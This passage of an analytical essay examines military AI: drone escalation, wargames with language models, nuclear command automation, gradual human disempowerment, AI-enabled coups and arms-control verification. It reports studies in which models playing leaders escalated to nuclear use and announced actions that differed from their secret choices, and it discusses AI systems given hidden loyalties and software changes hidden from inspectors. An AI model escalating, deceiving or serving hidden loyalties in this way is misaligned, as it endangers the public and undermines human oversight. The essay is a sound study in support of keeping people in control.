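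Engineers can also build machines that wait, because a drone, like Arkin's robots, doesn't need to protect itself. In the border example, the fighting would die down if only one country changed its rule so that its drones responded with 70% of the force they detect. Even with the 20% overestimate, its responses would be 0.84 times as strong as the attacks they follow, while the other country's would still be 1.08 times as strong. Each pair of responses would therefore multiply the force by about 0.91, and after 30 responses the fighting would have fallen to less than a quarter of its original level.

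Experts reached a similar conclusion in a tabletop wargame that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution. According to Breaking Defense, they thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and unmanned ships even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. This is only expert opinion, and waiting is dangerous if the attack is real. But in this case, keeping a safeguard that a rival has dropped may leave a country safer, contrary to premise 3.

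### Wargames with human players

Nobody has seen two automated armies fight, so researchers have used wargames. In the wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND gave players autonomous systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because increasing autonomy shows resolve by making it harder to back down. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between countries, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate.

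One exploratory game is weak evidence of how often this would happen, and its result depends on what the designers and players assumed about the machines. But the players ran into the problem while trying to win, which suggests that it isn't only critics of autonomous weapons who can see it.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models made it possible to replace the human players in wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, now several generations old, run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

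In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same players. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models significantly. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have used nuclear weapons less than the models.

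Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models in a much longer contest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would really do. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and told only the model that had suffered it. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of violence:

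| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. In one case it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as controlled and strictly limited. These two cases are close to a war nobody chose, although the model's own choices had brought it to the point where a single accident could cause one.

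Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model ever picked one. Threats didn't work well. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Much of the press coverage used the 95% figure, but writers have disagreed about what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats, while Payne's paper gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne also wrote that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all the games. Both statements are compatible with the table, because a game counts as nuclear if either side fires.

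Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got less alarming results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation at all.

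The models' answers were not very stable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in a random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though there may be good strategic reasons to advise North Korea differently from France. There is no good reason for language to affect a launch decision, but Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

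### What can these games show about real systems?

The models may have escalated because of their instructions in the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to heavy nuclear use.

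League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model's disposition. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) instead points to the writing about nuclear strategy that models learn from, which contains far more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson admit that they can't tell which explanation is right, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a list. They propose running a few hundred games with one model to find out. If they are right about objectives, that is not very reassuring, because a country in a real dispute usually wants to settle it on its own terms.

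Running the same game a thousand times would measure one model's behaviour precisely, but it wouldn't show whether real leaders or weapons behave that way. League and Dawson also found that in their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was repeating history. Its behaviour in a nuclear crisis is harder to check because, as Wiener argued, nobody has enough real experience of nuclear war.

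A drone swarm's software also has a narrower job than a language model playing a president, and it works from sensor readings instead of a written story, so the games are a poor guide to how often a swarm would start a fight. They are more useful for judging models that might advise officials, though even there they are better for finding faults than for certifying safety. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time, and Payne describes it as passive. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. The two sets of games also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change, but a ministry that had tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it was restrained.

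### Stanislav Petrov and the false-launch calculation

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The cause was apparently sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

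Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war is an exaggeration. But his superiors would have had only minutes to decide how to respond to a confirmed attack. A computer could have applied his reasoning if somebody had programmed it to, but engineers who had foreseen the problem with the clouds would have fixed the satellites. Petrov was useful because he could draw on knowledge that the warning system didn't have.

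A simple calculation shows how much such a check could be worth. Suppose two countries each have an automatic launch system, and each system has an independent 1% chance every year of launching by mistake. The chance that neither does so in 30 years is 0.99 to the power 60, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one false launch is about 45%. If each country adds a human check that stops nine in ten false launches, the yearly chance falls to 0.1% per system, and the chance over 30 years falls to about 6%:

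| | Yearly chance per system | Chance of a false launch in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 1% | 45% |
| Check stops one in five | 0.8% | 38% |
| Check stops nine in ten | 0.1% | 6% |
| Check stops nine in ten, but people add mistaken launches of their own | 0.3% | 16% |

The second row could describe a tired officer who believes the computer, and Danzig would probably think it more realistic. The last row allows for panic. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Others dispute the details. If the account is true, one person nearly started a nuclear war and another prevented it. In the calculation, the human check is worth having if people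 add fewer mistaken launches than they stop, which here means less than 0.9% a year.

We don't know the true figures for any row. A system with a 1% yearly risk of a mistake has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without one, so we would learn very little from a clean record. The Cold War record is weak evidence for the same reason. Altmann and Sauer note that people recognised several false warnings of nuclear attack in time, including one that came from a training tape. But a human check that stopped only seven in ten false warnings would still have a 17% chance of stopping five in a row. The successes are encouraging, but they don't show that people would stop nine in ten.

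### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in about 1985 so that the country could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. In the usual account, the leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the General Staff, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

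The main dispute is whether Perimeter needed those officers. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman wrote that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but decided to keep people in it. Some former Soviet officials have described a version that sensors could trigger without a crew. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but outsiders can't check how it works now.

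Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might need an AI system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and give the order.

The best argument for such a system is that threats and persuasion can't stop it from responding. An attacker might hope that a president whose capital had already been destroyed would see no point in killing millions more people, but couldn't expect such restraint from a machine. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. However, such a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter largely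 secret. Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, later gave a different reason for building it. He said that Soviet leaders who knew retaliation was certain could wait when they received a doubtful warning, and would be less likely to launch by mistake.

Yarynich's reason is a good one, but it doesn't require removing people. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines what to do if the government has been destroyed. The submarines are hard to find, so the commanders can take days to make sure that it has been. The United States has such submarines too, so it depends less on a decision in the first few minutes than Lowther and McGiffin's argument suggests. Autonomy could also help without controlling any launch. War on the Rocks (2022) suggests that long-lasting unmanned vehicles could make a country's forces harder to destroy, and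 so reduce its fear of losing everything in a first strike. That fear matters because Horowitz expects the countries least confident that they could retaliate to be the most tempted to automate their nuclear systems.

Automatic retaliation also has to deter more launches than it causes if it is to reduce the danger. With the figures above, removing the check that stops nine in ten false launches raises their yearly chance from about 0.2% to 2%. Automatic retaliation would therefore have to lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1.8 percentage points. If that chance was only 1%, even perfect deterrence would leave both countries in more danger. An automatic system makes sense only if a deliberate attack is quite likely or the machine almost never makes mistakes.

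### The promise to keep people in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said this in some form by August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues; the exceptions were Israel and North Korea. Some people who favour strong nuclear forces also support the principle. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

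The Lima agreement is evidence against the idea that rivalry forces countries to automate everything, since the two strongest competitors in AI both rejected its most dangerous use. But it was a political statement, not a treaty, and it didn't set up inspections or define human control. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. Experts also told Hirsh that it was getting harder to separate nuclear decisions from decisions about conventional weapons. Leaders could keep the Lima promise and still face a nuclear crisis that began with automated drones.

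They could also keep the promise and rely on software for everything except the order itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has distracted people from more realistic threats. Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, thinks decision support could itself be destabilising if it replaces the critical thinking and empathy of the people it advises. Peters, by contrast, wants the Pentagon to use language models to help it understand how a crisis might escalate. Under the promise as it stands, a president could have ten minutes to decide whether to launch, relying on software for the warning, the damage estimate and the list of options.

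## Would people still control an economy and an army that ran without them?

A president who depends on software for everything except the final order still has the legal authority to decide but may have little influence over what happens. A whole society could end up in the same position, with people keeping their votes, shares and official titles while machines ran the economy and the army. Whether people were still in control would depend on what, besides the law, made anyone act on those votes and shares.

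In *Position* (2025), the conference version of their January paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any machine seizing power. People would hand over one task after another for sensible reasons, and eventually find that their institutions no longer served them.

### Why institutions have served people

The argument starts with two reasons why economies and governments have served people tolerably well so far. People control them openly, by voting, buying things and giving instructions, and these institutions also couldn't run without people. A factory owner needs workers fit enough to turn up and customers who can pay. A government needs people to earn the income it taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them healthy and educated.

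If machines do the work more cheaply, competition pushes firms to use them, and firm owners no longer need fit workers. If most tax revenue comes from companies run by machines, a government loses less by neglecting its citizens. Cultural ideas that made people unproductive used to hurt the groups that adopted them, but a society that no longer needs human labour could adopt such ideas and still prosper.

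People may start to lose control while they still hold the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient than people working alone but reflect human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues think these losses reinforce one another. Companies that earn huge sums from machines can pay for lobbying and media that favour more automation. A government that listens to them relaxes its rules, and voters who have heard for years that machines decide better may not object. Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that experts on one system tend to expect another system to fix the problem. They are right that states can regulate economies, culture can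 influence states and economic power can shape culture, but each system becomes less able to correct the others if all three need people less and less.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose people's wealth grows by 5% a year for 20 years while the whole economy grows by 20% a year. They become about 2.7 times as rich, but their share of the economy falls by 93%. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might happily accept it. But if machines' demand for land and energy also makes food and housing five times as expensive, people can afford only about half as much of them as before. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes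 a lot of resources. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Countries that live on oil are a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. *Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens. Those two countries better support the narrower claim that a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes can be generous without giving them much say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which gives some support to the paper's advice to pass the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to. However, Norway still needs its people's work, so it can't show what happens when a government needs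 nothing from them.

### Would owners and voters still be in charge?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, disputes most of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that when machines do all the work, people lose their wages but still receive profits because they own the companies. If the machines earned wages, competition among them would push those wages down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the machines' income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

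People already control many organisations they don't run. A retired teacher with shares in an airline can't fly its planes or judge its maintenance, but she and the other shareholders can replace the board. Voters can likewise replace a government, though most have never worked in a ministry. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control if the AI were aligned, meaning that it pursued the aims people wanted it to pursue. For example, an AI that read every bill for a nurse and truthfully told her which ones would hurt her might represent her better than a legislator who has never met her.

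Kulveit replies that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, so this answer makes people rely more on the institution whose loyalty is in doubt. He adds that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in how it does so. In the thirteenth century, he had a lot of say over how his officials collected customs duties and could spend the proceeds. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth that the Industrial Revolution created.

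One reader objected that the kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up what remained after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. The power also passed to other people, who were often rich or numerous enough to demand it. So the examples show that owning things and holding a title don't guarantee control, but they don't show that people as a whole can lose it.

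Davidson's strongest objection is to this last step. He agrees that most people could lose influence, but he can't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI was aligned. They could ask it what was about to happen to them, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

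Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, whose nominal heads often serve them more than they control them. A government's AI might serve the state itself, in which case officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which they no longer control their AI. Leaders who refused could fall behind those who accepted. An AI that faithfully represents people might also perform worse than one that doesn't, so competitors might not use it even if engineers knew how to build it.

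Davidson seems right that some people would probably keep control for much longer than others. But if the nurse's vote and small shareholding no longer affect anything, it hardly matters to her whether twelve executives hold the power or nobody does. His objection counters the claim that all of humanity will be disempowered, but most people still could be.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the thesis on sociological grounds. He argues that it includes plenty of feedback that worsens disempowerment and none that slows it, as if people would watch their own decline and do nothing. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička also expects the United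 States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he doubts that any loss of control would be the same everywhere.

Davidson asks whether the economy, the state and culture might keep one another on course if they reinforce one another and all serve people reasonably well now. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence over the economy, and each loss causes another *r* times as large, first in politics, then in culture, and so on around the loop. If *r* is below 1, the total loss is 10/(1 − *r*), which is 20 when *r* is 0.5 and 100 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses never stop growing. Protests, strikes and new laws all reduce *r*. The thesis holds only if *r* is near 1 or above it. Its critics think *r* is much lower, but nobody has measured it.

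People's bargaining power may also change over time. The writers' strike worked because the studios couldn't make programmes without writers. If AI could have written the scripts well enough, the studios might have let the writers stay on strike. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be well placed to organise, but skill helps strikers only while their employer needs it. As he says, people will probably resist, and they will have much more bargaining power if they do so early.

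People who can't strike can still riot or rebel. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution, so their thesis depends partly on what happens to the army.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers need soldiers to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

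The number of people who must cooperate with an unlawful order greatly affects whether it is carried out. Suppose the order must pass through 50 people, any of whom could stop it, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8%. If machines replace all but three of these people, the chance rises to 86%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch what their comrades do and rulers choose commanders for their loyalty. But a ruler still has to worry more about 50 people than about three. This is one reason Robert Work thought authoritarian governments might like autonomous weapons.

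Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this political argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and AI could remove that requirement. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build such systems might give them a hidden loyalty. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. In each case people use obedient AI to take power, so making AI more obedient doesn't solve the problem. Davidson considers such coups more worrying than gradual disempowerment, because they could concentrate power further and may leave too little time to respond.

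Refusal can also do harm. Soldiers can disobey an elected government, and human armies have carried out many coups. An automated army that followed the law perfectly would do neither. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military systems to refuse illegal orders, and such systems might do so more consistently than frightened conscripts. But somebody can change the software. A ruler has to persuade or threaten 100,000 soldiers to change their minds, and some will tell others, whereas a single update might change 100,000 drones. For this reason, the three researchers also want independent inspections for hidden loyalties and don't want any single official to control the systems.

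### Getting control back

A society that disliked the results of full automation might decide to put people back in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on a system doesn't meet that standard by itself. Modern cities depend completely on electricity, but people can still change who runs the grid and what customers pay.

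People may be unable to restore lost skills quickly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than before, because the situation is abnormal, but has had less practice. She also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, which gives them skills their successors will never acquire. Operators get the least practice with the most reliable systems, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

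Recent evidence from medicine fits her argument. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI in some bowel examinations. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a growth that could become cancerous fell from about 28% before the clinics introduced AI to 22% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole fall. If AI explains most of it, these doctors lost some of their skill within months.

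Lost skill also makes going back more expensive. Suppose a tax office could return to human staff for £5 million in the first year, but this cost doubles every five years as experienced people retire. The automated system costs the office £2 million a year more than it is worth, so going back would save £20 million over the next ten years. Going back in year 5 would cost £10 million and is clearly worthwhile. In year 15 it would cost £40 million, so the office will keep a system that it would never choose if it were starting again, even though every decision along the way may have been free and sensible.

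*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence with a bleaker ending. Human deliberation looks slow beside the machines, so institutions delegate more. People then lose their abilities, they can no longer challenge what the machines decide, and the loss becomes irreversible. The sequence is plausible, but each step could fail. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end would be about 41%. People also sometimes recover an abandoned skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and resumed in 2015, because ships had come to depend on satellites that an enemy might disrupt. Resuming was fairly easy because there were still people who could teach the subject.

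Davidson thinks most of the work can wait because the process will be slow. He expects people to understand the problem better once it begins, and to have better AI to help them solve it. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control of the armed forces could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority. Researchers don't yet have a formal definition of such a decline or a way to measure it. The tax office's costs are another reason not to wait, since a problem that is cheap to fix when it begins may be very expensive to fix by the time it is obvious.

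### A pension run by machines

Suppose machines entirely manage a 45-year-old nurse's £200,000 pension. They choose the investments, vote her shares and supervise one another. Her control depends on being able to understand what they do, change their aims, and leave at a cost she can afford.

She probably doesn't understand her present pension either. She relies on trustees, auditors and a regulator to understand it for her, and a truthful AI could explain her investments better than the annual statement does. But she would need to know whether the explanation was true, and if the fund invests in companies that machines also run, human auditors may be unable to check it. She could ask an AI from another supplier, which would help unless it had the same weaknesses as the first. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive shared the weaknesses of the AI it managed.

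Changing the aims looks easier. If she doesn't want to invest in weapons, she can tell the fund, and a machine may follow that instruction more carefully than a human manager would. But she can't change much about the companies themselves without the help of other savers. They would need to find one another, agree on a demand and have a court enforce it, and courts belong to the state.

Her freedom to leave is harder to judge. A 1% exit charge would cost her £2,000, which is bearable, while a 30% charge would cost £60,000. A government could cap the charge, but if every other pension works the same way, switching wouldn't take her out of the automated economy. Suppose companies that people still run return 2% a year and automated ones return 8%. Over 20 years, her £200,000 would grow to about £297,000 in the companies run by people and £932,000 in the automated ones. Leaving would therefore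 cost her roughly £635,000 even with no exit charge, and few people would do it, although they would be formally free to.

The nurse also has more to lose than a saver does today. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out to Davidson that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If machines have taken the nurse's job, she is in the same position as the pensioner, even though she is only 45.

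The optimists still have a good case here. She could have about as much control over her pension as she has now, and probably more money, if she had honest records, a choice of suppliers, capped charges and courts that enforced her rights. All of these protections come from a government that listens to her, which is why the army matters.

A citizen would find it much harder to control an automated army. She can't inspect its software, because an enemy could learn from whatever the government told her. Citizens don't know their army's plans today either, but some soldiers speak up when they see something terrible. She can vote for another government to change the army's aims, but that works only if the army accepts the result, which may depend on a few people who control the software. She can withdraw only by emigrating, because she can't choose another army as she might choose another pension.

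A whole country could withdraw by replacing the machines with soldiers, but it would need about ten years to develop experienced sergeants and would be weak in the meantime. It could instead keep some soldiers throughout. At £80,000 each, 20,000 soldiers would cost £1.6 billion a year, less than 3% of a £60 billion defence budget. They would preserve the skills, but they couldn't defeat the automated army if a ruler turned it on them.

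People would be a much better safeguard if the machines needed their consent for certain operations, because then they could refuse. Such a rule would be dangerous for a ship's gun that has 15 seconds to fire. But a ruler who wants to send drones into his own capital rarely faces so short a deadline, so requiring dozens of officers and officials to approve such an operation first would do little to weaken the country against a foreign enemy.

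## Can rivals keep people in charge by law or agreement?

A government can pass a law requiring dozens of officers to approve any drone attack on its own capital without needing its rivals to agree. It will be much less willing to require approvals at the front if the enemy doesn't. According to premise 4, no law or agreement can hold everyone back. Whether that is true depends partly on who is competing. A regulator can demand records from rival banks in the same country and fine them, but hostile armies have no authority above them, so each must find out for itself whether the other is keeping its promise.

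### What could an inspector see?

Arms inspectors have mostly counted and measured objects. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads with a detector. The Soviet Union couldn't change the number of warheads shortly before an inspection.

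Human control of a drone is hard to verify because it may depend on a single software setting. Suppose a treaty requires human approval for every strike, and a country removes that step from 100 of its 1,000 drones. An inspector who examines 20 drones at random has about an 88% chance of picking at least one altered drone. But if the country can restore the step with a software update before the visit and remove it again afterwards, the inspector will find nothing, even if she examines all 1,000.

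Reading the software more closely might not help. Researchers are trying to translate the inner workings of neural networks into concepts people can understand, but according to the same paper, their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The inspected country also has a good reason to refuse, because an enemy who knew exactly how a drone recognises a tank could learn how to disguise one. It may therefore reject inspections thorough enough to prove its compliance.

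Outsiders could still learn something about human control from the pace of a battle. If an army with 100 drone operators carried out 10,000 attacks in an hour, the operators spent at most 36 seconds on each attack on average, so they can't have examined the targets carefully. But this evidence would come only after the war had begun.

### Proposed remedies

The paper on arms control, by two researchers at an American government laboratory, urges AI researchers to take a leading role in solving these problems. It proposes that countries agree on which parts of a military system, such as its code, training data or logs, others may inspect without learning its secrets. It also suggests monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. The researchers suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, though they say this still needs testing.

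Monitoring computing power might reveal that a country was training a large model to plan campaigns. It would reveal much less about whether people still check a weapon's decisions, because software that recognises vehicles can run on a cheap drone, and removing the requirement for an operator's approval takes no extra computing power.

Safeguards that resist tampering, which the paper also recommends, look more useful here. Each drone could have a sealed part that armed the warhead only after an operator sent a fresh code, and that recorded every code. Inspectors could later compare the codes with the attacks. The sealed part would make it harder to remove the check with a software update, but a country could build and hide other drones without the part. The record also couldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target or pressed the button by reflex.

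The paper suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep human control of their forces. Its reasoning is that machines pursuing military objectives without any human compassion would be worse than even untrustworthy officers. The game between two rivals supports this. With the payoffs in that example, each side lost 1 point by keeping its own human check and gained 4 points if the other side kept one, so both would gain from an agreement to keep their checks. But each would gain even more by secretly dropping its own check while the other side kept one, so the agreement needs some way to detect cheating.

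### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

In October 1995, countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons were close to being deployed, as the US Army had been developing one that fitted on a rifle and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. The ban has largely held for three decades, even though it has no inspectors and an army could probably build such a laser in secret.

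One reason is that armies gave up little. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and the ban still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Blinding people also horrified the public, and a country whose own troops might be blinded in return had some reason not to use such weapons. Under premise 3, a country that cheated would have taken very little from its rivals.

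The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, even though it was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. Around the time the convention entered into force in 1975, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

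This convention had no inspectors either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives three reasons why decades of negotiation have failed to add them. Private firms do the research as well as governments, laboratories worldwide can now do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three reasons apply to military AI, which is also easier to hide because software can be copied and changed without building anything. A country could surely hide a setting in its drones if a programme with tens of thousands of staff could stay mostly hidden for over a decade.

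However, the Soviet case supports premise 4 better than it supports the full argument. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention, and the Soviet programme didn't defeat or ruin it, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Contrary to premise 3, the honest side survived years of cheating. An agreement can be worth having even if some countries break it, as long as the honest ones can survive the disadvantage.

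A narrow ban on autonomous weapons might therefore have a better chance than a broad one. If it covered weapons that target people but not guns that shoot down missiles, a navy could keep the machines it needs most urgently. But Ukraine and Russia both use drones against soldiers every day, so they would give up more than armies did by accepting the ban on blinding lasers.

### The talks in Geneva

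Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the laser ban. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each party were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be about 28%.

On 5 September 2026, the 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). As the next step, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. A conference that meets only every five years was due to decide on the mandate in November.

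In October, 163 states backed a call for treaty negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Opposition has grown slightly. UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed with 166 votes in favour and three against, and the United States was not one of the three. In November 2025, a similar resolution received 156 votes in favour and five against, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

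China was not among the five countries that voted against the resolution in 2026. This is mildly encouraging, because American officials often cite competition with China as a reason to automate. But not voting against a resolution commits China to far less than accepting inspections would.

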